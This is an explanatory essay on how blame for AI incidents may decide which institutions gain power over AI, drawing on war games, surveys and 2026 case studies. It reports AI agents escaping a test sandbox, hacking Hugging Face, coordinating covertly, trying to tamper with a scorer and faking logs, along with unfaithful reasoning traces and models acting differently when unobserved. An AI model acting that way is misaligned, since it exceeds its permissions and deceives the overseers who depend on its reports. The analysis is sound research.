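# Who Is Blamed for an AI Incident, and Which Institution Gains Power

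## What is attribution, and how could it move power between institutions?

Attribution is a judgment, made with some degree of confidence, about who or what is responsible for an incident. The term is most familiar from computer security, where investigators try to identify who broke into a network. It also applies to AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes or enables real harm or unauthorized access, whoever is at fault. The possible culprits are a foreign state, a criminal, a careless developer, and the AI model itself, acting without anyone's instructions.

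The choice among them affects more than punishment. Governments are still working out who should have the power to decide who may train, release, use or shut down frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A country tends to turn to its generals and spies when it believes a foreign military attacked it, and to judges and inspectors when it believes a company was careless. If AI follows the same pattern, whoever decides who is to blame for a serious incident also helps decide who runs the technology afterwards. It is still unclear whether AI will follow it. Most of the evidence is American, and other countries divide the same work among their institutions differently.

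### Which system acted, who deployed it, who ordered it

"Who did it?" can have several true answers at once. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* illustrates this with an imaginary attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man named George has hijacked from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned that something at a San Francisco defense facility was causing him problems.

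Investigators can trace the machines from logs and malware, if the trail is complete enough. They need other evidence to show that George was at the keyboard, because somebody else could have used his password. Forensic skill can't settle whom George was working for. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, Russia or the crime group, and that without an agreed international rule the choice depends on policy and political judgment. So the finding most likely to bring in the military instead of the police is also the one that technical evidence constrains least.

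In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) apply a similar sequence of questions to cyber weapons that act without a human approving each step: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. They give each question its own legal test, and answering one does not answer the next. For Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and came to light in 2010, they rate the technical evidence as strong, yet no public record identifies the unit or commander who authorized it.

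The command test is hard to meet even with good records. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior must have had actual information pointing to offenses, and that awareness of some risk was not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be liable if they "should have known" of the crimes, but a system working at machine speed may cause harm before its commander has any warning.

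Attributing an AI incident outside war means establishing which model acted, who was running it (a customer, the developer's own staff, or a thief with a stolen copy), and who, if anyone, told it to do what it did. Unlike ordinary hacking, which always has a person behind it, an AI agent's actions may not have been directed by anyone.

### The actor and the cause

Suppose an AI agent working for a shipping company deletes a port's booking records, and the logs prove that this agent sent the commands from the company's account. That settles the actor attribution, the finding of who or what carried out the actions, but not the causal explanation, the account of why the actor did it. The same logs are consistent with four explanations. A foreign intelligence service might have hidden an instruction in an email that the agent read. An extortionist might have done the same. The developer might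 have shipped the agent without a safety check that its own engineers had asked for. Or the agent, told to clear a backlog, might have found that deleting the bookings cleared it.

Real incidents look much like this. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) reviewed AI incidents that became public between February and September 2026. They separately rated their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. Of the 16 entries in their table, 13 get "high" for the actor, but only one, an academic experiment on pricing, gets "high" for the cause. The sample is skewed because it contains only incidents that were noticed and disclosed, and it excludes human-directed misuse, which raises the scores for the actor. But the reasoning an agent writes down as it works is an unreliable guide to why it acted, which explains the low scores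 for cause and would apply to other incidents too.

One of their cases shows how much the second question can matter. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests. It attributed this mainly to the test set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing this. The actor attribution stayed the same throughout, but the causal explanation changed, and some of the blame shifted from careless humans toward the model.

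### How much proof is enough

US intelligence agencies attach low, moderate or high confidence to their judgments, and private security firms have adapted the scale. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, for example, ties high confidence to sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources, and few gaps or assumptions. The label rates the evidence behind a judgment, not the probability that the judgment is correct, and a high-confidence judgment can be wrong.

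Lin uses a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant as a worked example. Mandiant had high confidence that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army was behind a long spying campaign. Its evidence included internet addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and targets in industries that China had marked as strategic. Mandiant still conceded that another secret, well-funded organization of Chinese speakers might have spent years doing the same work just outside the unit's base.

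A US prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which for most serious crimes includes proving a state of mind such as intent or knowledge. A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show carelessness and the harm it caused, but not intent. By contrast, an intelligence assessment has no fixed threshold, and officials can act on moderate confidence if they think waiting would be worse.

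The thresholds differ because mistakes do different kinds of harm. A wrongful conviction takes away an innocent person's liberty, so criminal courts require more proof, even though some guilty people will go free. A civil case usually moves money between two parties, and an error against either side does about the same harm. Intelligence agencies weigh the harm of acting on a wrong assessment against the harm of doing nothing while an attack continues, and the accused gets no hearing.

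The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify sanctions against a foreign government and an award of damages, but not enough to convict anyone. The institutions that need the least proof can act first, which may give them an advantage over the others regardless of who was responsible.

### Four culprits and the institutions they bring in

No single US law assigns AI incidents to institutions based on the culprit, so the table matches each culprit with the institutions whose ordinary duties are closest to handling such a case. Cyber Command is the US military command for operations in computer networks. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the civilian agency that defends federal networks and advises infrastructure owners.

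| Suspected culprit | US bodies likely to come in | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign state | National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies; Cyber Command; White House national security staff; Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments | Spy, disrupt networks abroad, impose sanctions and export controls, indict foreign officers |
| Criminal | FBI; Justice Department; criminal courts; CISA in support of victims | Search, seize, arrest, prosecute |
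| Negligent developer | Civil courts; Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection agency); state attorneys general | Award damages, fine, order changes in practice |
| Autonomous model | No clear lead; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing office); Congress; the developer itself | Test models, write new law, withdraw or retrain the model |

Real cases will fall into more than one row. Lin points out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were both a national security matter and a crime, and George would concern both the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Investigators also have to start sorting a case early, because US law has different rules for gathering information at home and abroad, for criminal cases and for intelligence, and about citizens and foreigners. They need a working guess about the culprit before they know which rules apply, and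 the guess may affect what they find.

In the last row, nobody ordered the act and nobody was careless enough to blame. This creates a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Any of the institutions in the other rows could try to fill that gap.

### What there is to control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay, separates four powers that talk of governments "taking over" AI lumps together: custody of the systems, authority over their release, control of access, and the final say over their use. It predicts that the US government will gather these powers gradually. The government first asks to see safety tests, incident reports, and the locations of large computing clusters. Then it sets conditions, such as vetted users, limits on releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make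 up a trained model), or a government say over models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. A licensing system would belong at this stage. Later, the work of the companies and the state starts to merge through classified development, reliance on defense contracts, and government priority on chips and electricity.

Full nationalization, in which the state takes over a company, is the most extreme measure, and The Cairo Review predicts it only if the milder measures fail or a crisis occurs. In a partial nationalization, the government might buy a minority stake, as it did in the chipmaker Intel, or hold a special share that carries a veto.

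These powers would go to different institutions. Testing suits a technical office, licensing suits a regulator, and classified development suits the military and the intelligence agencies. Courts can cost a developer a lot of money without gaining any say over its next release. Anyone who claims that an institution "gained power" after an incident has to specify which of these powers it gained.

### Why blame might steer power

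Half of the theory comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). A causal story is an account of how a bad situation came about. People who get their story accepted can say who is to blame and make somebody the legitimate "fixer" of the problem. Stone later described disputes over these stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, 2015).

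Stone sorted the stories into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets out with examples. In some, the cause is an accident, such as a flood. In others, it is intention, or inadvertence, where well-meaning people cause a result they did not foresee. In mechanical stories, the cause is something without a will of its own that humans have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results. Stone's definition, written in 2002, could almost describe an AI agent, although several of the agents of 2026 did things that nobody had designed them to do. People can also switch from one kind of story to another when it helps them. After somebody in Hawaii sent out a false missile alert in 2018, officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

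This alone can't explain which institution responds to an AI incident. A foreign army and a ransomware gang both belong under intention, yet one would bring in Cyber Command and the other the FBI. The idea of a policy venue helps explain the difference. A policy venue is the institution that has the authority to deal with a problem once people define it in a certain way. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) argue that different venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time. One of their cases is drug abuse, where policy can range from education and treatment to criminal punishment, depending on how the public understands the problem. Another is nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity too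 cheap to meter. Twenty years later they saw it as a danger, and the friendly arrangement between officials and companies that had run the industry collapsed.

Together, the two theories give a mechanism. An attribution defines the incident as an attack, a crime, a failure of care or a malfunction. That definition fits one venue better than the others, and that venue gets the authority to fix the problem. This extends both theories quite far. Baumgartner and Jones tracked eight issues over 50 to 80 years, and a finding of blame in the weeks after one incident is a much smaller change than a shift in how a whole country sees nuclear power.

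### Two rival explanations

The pursuit of power could also shape attribution. An institution that already wants control over AI has a reason to favor the attribution that would justify it, and a developer under suspicion has a reason to prefer blaming a foreign hacker. Stone's own work leans toward this explanation, since it holds that the parties to such disputes only act as if they were looking for the true cause. The explanation also fits Warnement's account of "prepackaged solutions" that policymakers keep ready for a suitable event. Warnement cites aviation research, according to which the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 had already produced many security proposals before September 11. Many people suspected a bomb in the TWA case, and their suspicion added to those proposals even though US accident investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank explosion.

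Alternatively, attribution may hardly matter, because the institution that already has the staff, legal powers and access to the president would take charge whoever was to blame. A Cairo Review essay lists four triggers for tighter US control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold of ability, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these depends on knowing who caused an incident. In June 2026 the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way around its safeguards. By the essay's account, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised that decision, with no public finding that anyone had used the flaw to do harm.

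Public health offers evidence on the same side. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's categories to newspaper coverage of measles in the United States. Over time, journalists moved from stories of inadvertence to stories of intention, about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associates stories of intention with conservatives, but vaccination policy meanwhile moved in a liberal direction, with more federal involvement and more power to require the vaccine. This is weak evidence, since the study covers only one disease in two newspapers.

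### What each view predicts

If attribution affects which institution gains power, we would expect power to shift only after a culprit is named. When two incidents do similar harm but have different culprits, different institutions should end up in charge. If the named culprit changes, authority should at least start to move. Crisis exercises, such as those run by the research organization RAND, are one way to look for these patterns without waiting for a disaster.

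If institutions favor the attribution that suits them, we would expect agencies with the same evidence to disagree in ways that match their mandates. We would also expect them to have drafted proposals for new powers before the incident, to state findings that help them with more confidence than the evidence supports, and to resist corrections that would hurt them.

If law, capacity and politics determine which institution gains power, naming a culprit would change little. The same institutions would lead the response whether a state or a criminal group carried out the attack, and institutions would gain new powers before the attack was attributed, or without any attribution. A new statute, budget or administration would predict who is in charge better than attribution would.

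Some outcomes won't show which of the three views is right. If an agency gains a power after an attribution that turns out to be wrong, and keeps it, the attribution may still have caused the gain, because offices and budgets tend to outlive the reasons for them. The views can also combine, as when the law has already equipped a few institutions to act and attribution determines which of them gains power. Comparing when power first moved with when anyone named a culprit therefore gives better evidence than looking at who still holds the power ten years later.

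## Does the suspected culprit change what officials and the public want done?

If blame affects which institution gains power, people should want different responses depending on whom they suspect. Researchers can test this by presenting people with a fictional crisis and varying or withholding the culprit's identity.

RAND's exercises come closest to a serious AI incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

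### An attack with no known author

The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. Nobody knows who did it, but the players have to advise the president.

In all four runs, participants argued about the most likely culprit, and the response they wanted depended on who it was. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would keep China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the US might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, before the agent spread.

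China is the enemy in the first case and a badly needed partner in the last, so the players thought they had to choose. The US can't easily mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to work closely with it on a shared emergency. A wrong guess would also be hard to undo, since China would have less reason to help after watching American forces mobilize.

The players did find some "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever was to blame:

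- strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolate data centers that might be compromised
- make plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These steps would be a major use of government power. Isolating a data center could mean shutting down a frontier model, and the government would do it before anyone had settled on a culprit. This supports the view that attribution matters less than who can act. However, the players doubted that the government could do much of this alone, because private companies run many of the affected systems and employ most of the people who understand the models.

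A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown. All four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Naming the AI as the culprit led the groups to see China as a partner instead of a suspect, but they still considered military action. The threat had also grown by then, so the new culprit can't explain all of the change.

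Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues worked from notes on the discussions and don't report how many participants favored each response.

The bigger problem for the question of who gains power is that RAND gave every player a role on the National Security Council before the scenario began. No player represented a court or regulator that could take over the problem, and nobody had to write a law or a budget afterwards. The runs are good evidence of what people in those roles might recommend to a president, but very weak evidence of which agency would keep authority over AI after the crisis.

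The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that introduced the suspects in a different order. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, teams playing the CIA, the State Department, China and others started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. Signs of foreign interference came later, along with a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). This order could show whether people stick with their first suspect, but the institute's account lists only the questions the teams struggled with, not what they decided. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

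### When the culprit is only probable

Unlike RAND's players, real officials may not get a clear answer within a week. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A foreign state was the main suspect in each game, but the strength of the evidence differed. The players again took cabinet-level roles, and at the end the researchers asked them whether the United States was at war.

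| Suspect | Cyberattack | Deaths | Evidence against the suspect | Players who said "at war" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Winter blackouts | A few, indirect | Private firms disagree; no assessment yet from US intelligence | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, weak evidence about who was responsible made some players hesitate, because they doubted that allies would support the use of force. Some also wanted to be able to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. Others wanted to accuse Moscow immediately, and one said the group should be willing to "jump the gun." In the Iran game, by contrast, players called for military strikes straight away, and a few discussed regime change.

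The Iran game had better evidence and a stronger response, but it also had by far the most deaths and the weakest adversary, so the evidence may not explain the response. Players in the other two games worried about starting a world war with a nuclear power. In the China game, China was also blockading Taiwan, and the transcript mentions Taiwan 50 times and Chicago only 11. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose 30 to 40 further games to separate the variables.

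In the Russia game, one player also suggested sending the CIA and the National Security Agency into infrastructure that the government doesn't own, although the National Security Agency had not yet determined who was responsible. Another player asked sarcastically how anyone would sell that to the public. This was only one exchange in one game, but it suggests that officials might expand the role of intelligence agencies at home on the basis of a suspicion.

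When the researchers raised the attacker's intent, most players in all three CSIS games thought it didn't matter, but RAND's players wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose. The cause may matter more after an AI incident than after ordinary hacking. If a state's own hackers black out a city, officials know whom to hold responsible even if they can't tell what the hackers hoped to achieve. When an AI agent causes the blackout, officials need to know why it happened before they can tell whether there is anyone to retaliate against.

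Surveys can vary confidence about the culprit on its own, which three games can't. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler described fictional cyberattacks to 2,025 Americans and asked how they wanted the country to respond. In a typical question, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was behind one attack and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was behind another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), an article about the study, reports that public support requires about 60% certainty.

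That threshold depended on the suspect. When the agencies were 50% certain, respondents leaned more toward retaliation if the suspect was China than if it was Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. If the same holds for AI incidents, the public would need less evidence to accept a Chinese culprit than a British one, which would help any agency or company that gained from blaming China.

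Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also found that the public supported retaliation less when attribution was uncertain or the attack was discovered late. Surprisingly, they found no evidence that the scale of the attack mattered. By contrast, Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found in a survey experiment that Americans became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose. This disagreement makes it unclear how much of the difference between the CSIS games was due to their death tolls.

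### When the harm is the same

Another experiment, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Every cadet read about an attack on US forces in Somalia with the same casualties, four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Only the attacker and the type of attack varied. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber.

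The culprit changed the target of retaliation much more than it changed which institution the cadets wanted to retaliate. Of the cadets who read that the Iranian army was responsible, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran. Of those who read that an Iranian-sponsored group was responsible, only 7% did, even though 71% of them thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. But most cadets wanted a military response, armed or cyber, whoever the attacker was. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to want one against the group with no named sponsor than against the Iranian army.

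This evidence is limited. Future army officers are unlikely to turn to the police over an attack on soldiers abroad, and the survey let them choose only armed or cyber operations, sanctions, a denunciation or nothing, not arrests or trials.

The public also distinguishes between attackers. Leal and Musgrave found that Americans supported harsher retaliation when a terrorist group or a state agency was responsible than when the hackers were unaffiliated. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* reports an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, where people tended not to call an attack "cyberterrorism" if the attacker was unknown. That label lets governments use counterterrorism powers, so naming an attacker could make those powers easier to justify, although the experiment measured only how people classified the attacks.

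### Blaming the user, the developer or the AI

All of these studies except RAND's and the Institute for Security and Technology's are about human attackers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked how people divide responsibility between humans and an AI system. They recruited 689 people in the United Kingdom and the United States for five online experiments. Participants read a story in which someone's use of an AI system ends with hacked bank accounts, and rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

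The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 50 people per version. The effect size here is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts (misuse) | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
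| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI sought power and chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

Participants blamed the user for misuse and the AI for misalignment, but they did not blame an AI more for seeking power than for taking an illegal shortcut to a harmless goal. A safety researcher would see these as very different problems, and a government might too. If the public doesn't distinguish between them, public anger may be a poor guide to choosing between a narrow technical fix and much tighter control.

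People still blamed humans more than machines. In the third experiment, the AI asked a human for money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave that human a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision in the earlier experiment.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In the misuse version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the company had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role at around 80 in both. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user's request was harmless, but hardly changed the ratings for the AI. So people can blame an AI and still blame the company that made it, and the responsibility gap may be smaller in public opinion than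 in law.

How investigators describe a system could also shift the blame. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing.

All these scores are opinions about an invented bank theft in which the facts were certain. The developer was careless in both versions, so we can't tell how harshly people would judge a company that had tested its system properly and missed the danger. Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask what should happen next. Someone who gives a developer 80 out of 100 might want a lawsuit, a new regulator or a government takeover.

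## Who holds the evidence needed to attribute an AI incident?

Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly what the user, the developer and the AI had done. Investigators of a real incident have to obtain that information, and much of it belongs to a company that may be at fault.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and set-up instructions | Whoever ran the model; also the developer, if the model runs on its servers | What people asked the model to do |
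| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a task) | The developer, which may show customers only a summary | What the model wrote about its plans |
| Tool-call logs (the commands an agent issued) and account logs | Developer, customer, cloud provider | Which model acted, and through whose account |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer published them | Whether the model behaves the same way when conditions change |
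| Network records | The victim and its security contractors | What the intruder touched and where it connected from |
| Records of outside websites the agent used | Hosting and file-sharing companies, sometimes the public | Links between incidents |
| Signals intelligence (intercepted communications) | The National Security Agency and its foreign counterparts | Whether a government or a gang gave the orders |

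If a hacker runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on private machines, the developer has no logs of it. Investigators then have roughly the same evidence as after ordinary hacking. The best evidence exists when the model runs on a large company's servers, so incidents involving those companies may be easier to attribute.

In 11 of the 16 entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table of 2026 incidents, the evidence came only from developers, apart from some press coverage and an outside review that was still under way. The one entry with low confidence about who the actor was concerns a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected an AI agent's code. An unknown person was running the agent, and the only source was the victim.

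A developer's admission that its model did something harmful is usually convincing, since companies have little reason to confess falsely. The developer's explanation of the cause deserves less trust, because even a company that has to admit the act gains if people blame a faulty test instead of a dangerous model or careless managers.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a reasoning trace as an "account" rather than a confession. Sociologists use "account" to mean the explanation people give when someone questions their conduct. An account can be true, but it needs support from other evidence.

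In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, anyone reading the reasoning would have found a sensible explanation that left out the actual cause of the answer.

The audience may also affect what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that described Anthropic's security tests as simulations, published a malicious software package during one test. In follow-up experiments, the model was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

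Rerunning the task with one condition changed gives better evidence of the cause, but only someone with access to the model can do this. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often, so the absence of those signs probably contributed to the original behavior.

Traces still give investigators leads to check against the logs, and they can show that a warning was in the model's context when it acted.

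### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents being tested were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

Lemieux and Abouzeid date the intrusion to July 10–12, and OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11–13. Fortune (2026), using dates that Hugging Face had made public, reports that the attack ran from July 9 to July 13. The dates differ partly because the accounts start counting from different events. An agent found usable Hugging Face credentials on July 10, but agents first ran their own commands on the company's servers on July 11.

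On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events, but the model was "still not known." The company thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model that had no safeguards. Both possibilities suggest a human attacker. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, and at that point a criminal or a foreign state would have been a reasonable suspect.

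Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its own evidence. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network, and staff saw no connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the link on July 20:

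- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service.
- Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.
- Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside storage account, in its own investigation.

The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since a criminal could have broken into OpenAI's systems and attacked from there. The match between the two companies' records made a break-in much less likely, and OpenAI's logs showed its own agents carrying out the attack. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

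Attribution therefore took about ten days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for a human hacker.

### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but not what OpenAI had asked them to do or what they wrote as they worked. OpenAI had all of this, along with warnings going back two months. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control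 of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs, and resumed testing on July 7. The managers running incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

These warnings matter a lot for deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, but they were mostly outside the scope of the independent review. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

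OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the review notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledged making some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

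METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After asking for more, it received 1,196, some of which were also in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

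The review found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also changed the explanation for the attack. On July 21, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. But METR found that the agents could already produce an answer for any task within hours of finding each other. In their traces, the agents said they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got their answers. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat.

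Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence about the actor as high in this case, and confidence about the cause as medium and "contested." The dispute affects how worrying the incident is, because stealing answers is cheating on a test, while tampering with the scorer and the logs is closer to deceiving the people in charge.

Testing the model that led the attack would have been the most direct way to investigate the cause, but METR could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, a sensible precaution after a break-in. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either.

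The agents had also faked records of commands in over 7% of the transcripts METR studied. All the fakes METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more successful tampering. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

METR had too much text to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. The reviewers caught several errors and noticed that the model's summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They found no deliberate deception but doubted they would have detected it.

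OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack left out the specific instructions its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how strongly they pushed the agents toward hacking.

### What outsiders found later

In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs of earlier activity against Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over two user accounts. From May 13 the agents used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents seemed to be looking for a way in.

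OpenAI's report mentions May 13 only as the date when an agent used one exposed credential to look for a file. A spokesman said OpenAI had disclosed the event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence that the probing succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found that it was part of the July attack. Still, the probing suggests that agents had tested Hugging Face's defenses about two months before the break-in, which readers would not have learned from OpenAI's report.

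Wiedermann-Moeller could not check OpenAI's logs, so he based his attribution on similarities to known behavior. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne and another at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed with his attribution. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a similar case, in which the research lab Transluce used records from a web-scanning service to find agents probing public data providers. Transluce linked two of the three episodes to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. This method can connect one incident to another, but it can't show what the agents were asked to do, and a skilled imitator might copy the pattern.

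A developer can hold the decisive evidence without knowing it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees realized their AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a software package site, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. The reliability of a company's statement that it knows of no other incidents therefore depends on how thoroughly it searched for them.

### When a company names a foreign state

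OpenAI blamed itself, and the victim's records supported its account. In November 2025, Anthropic had blamed outsiders. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and it had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

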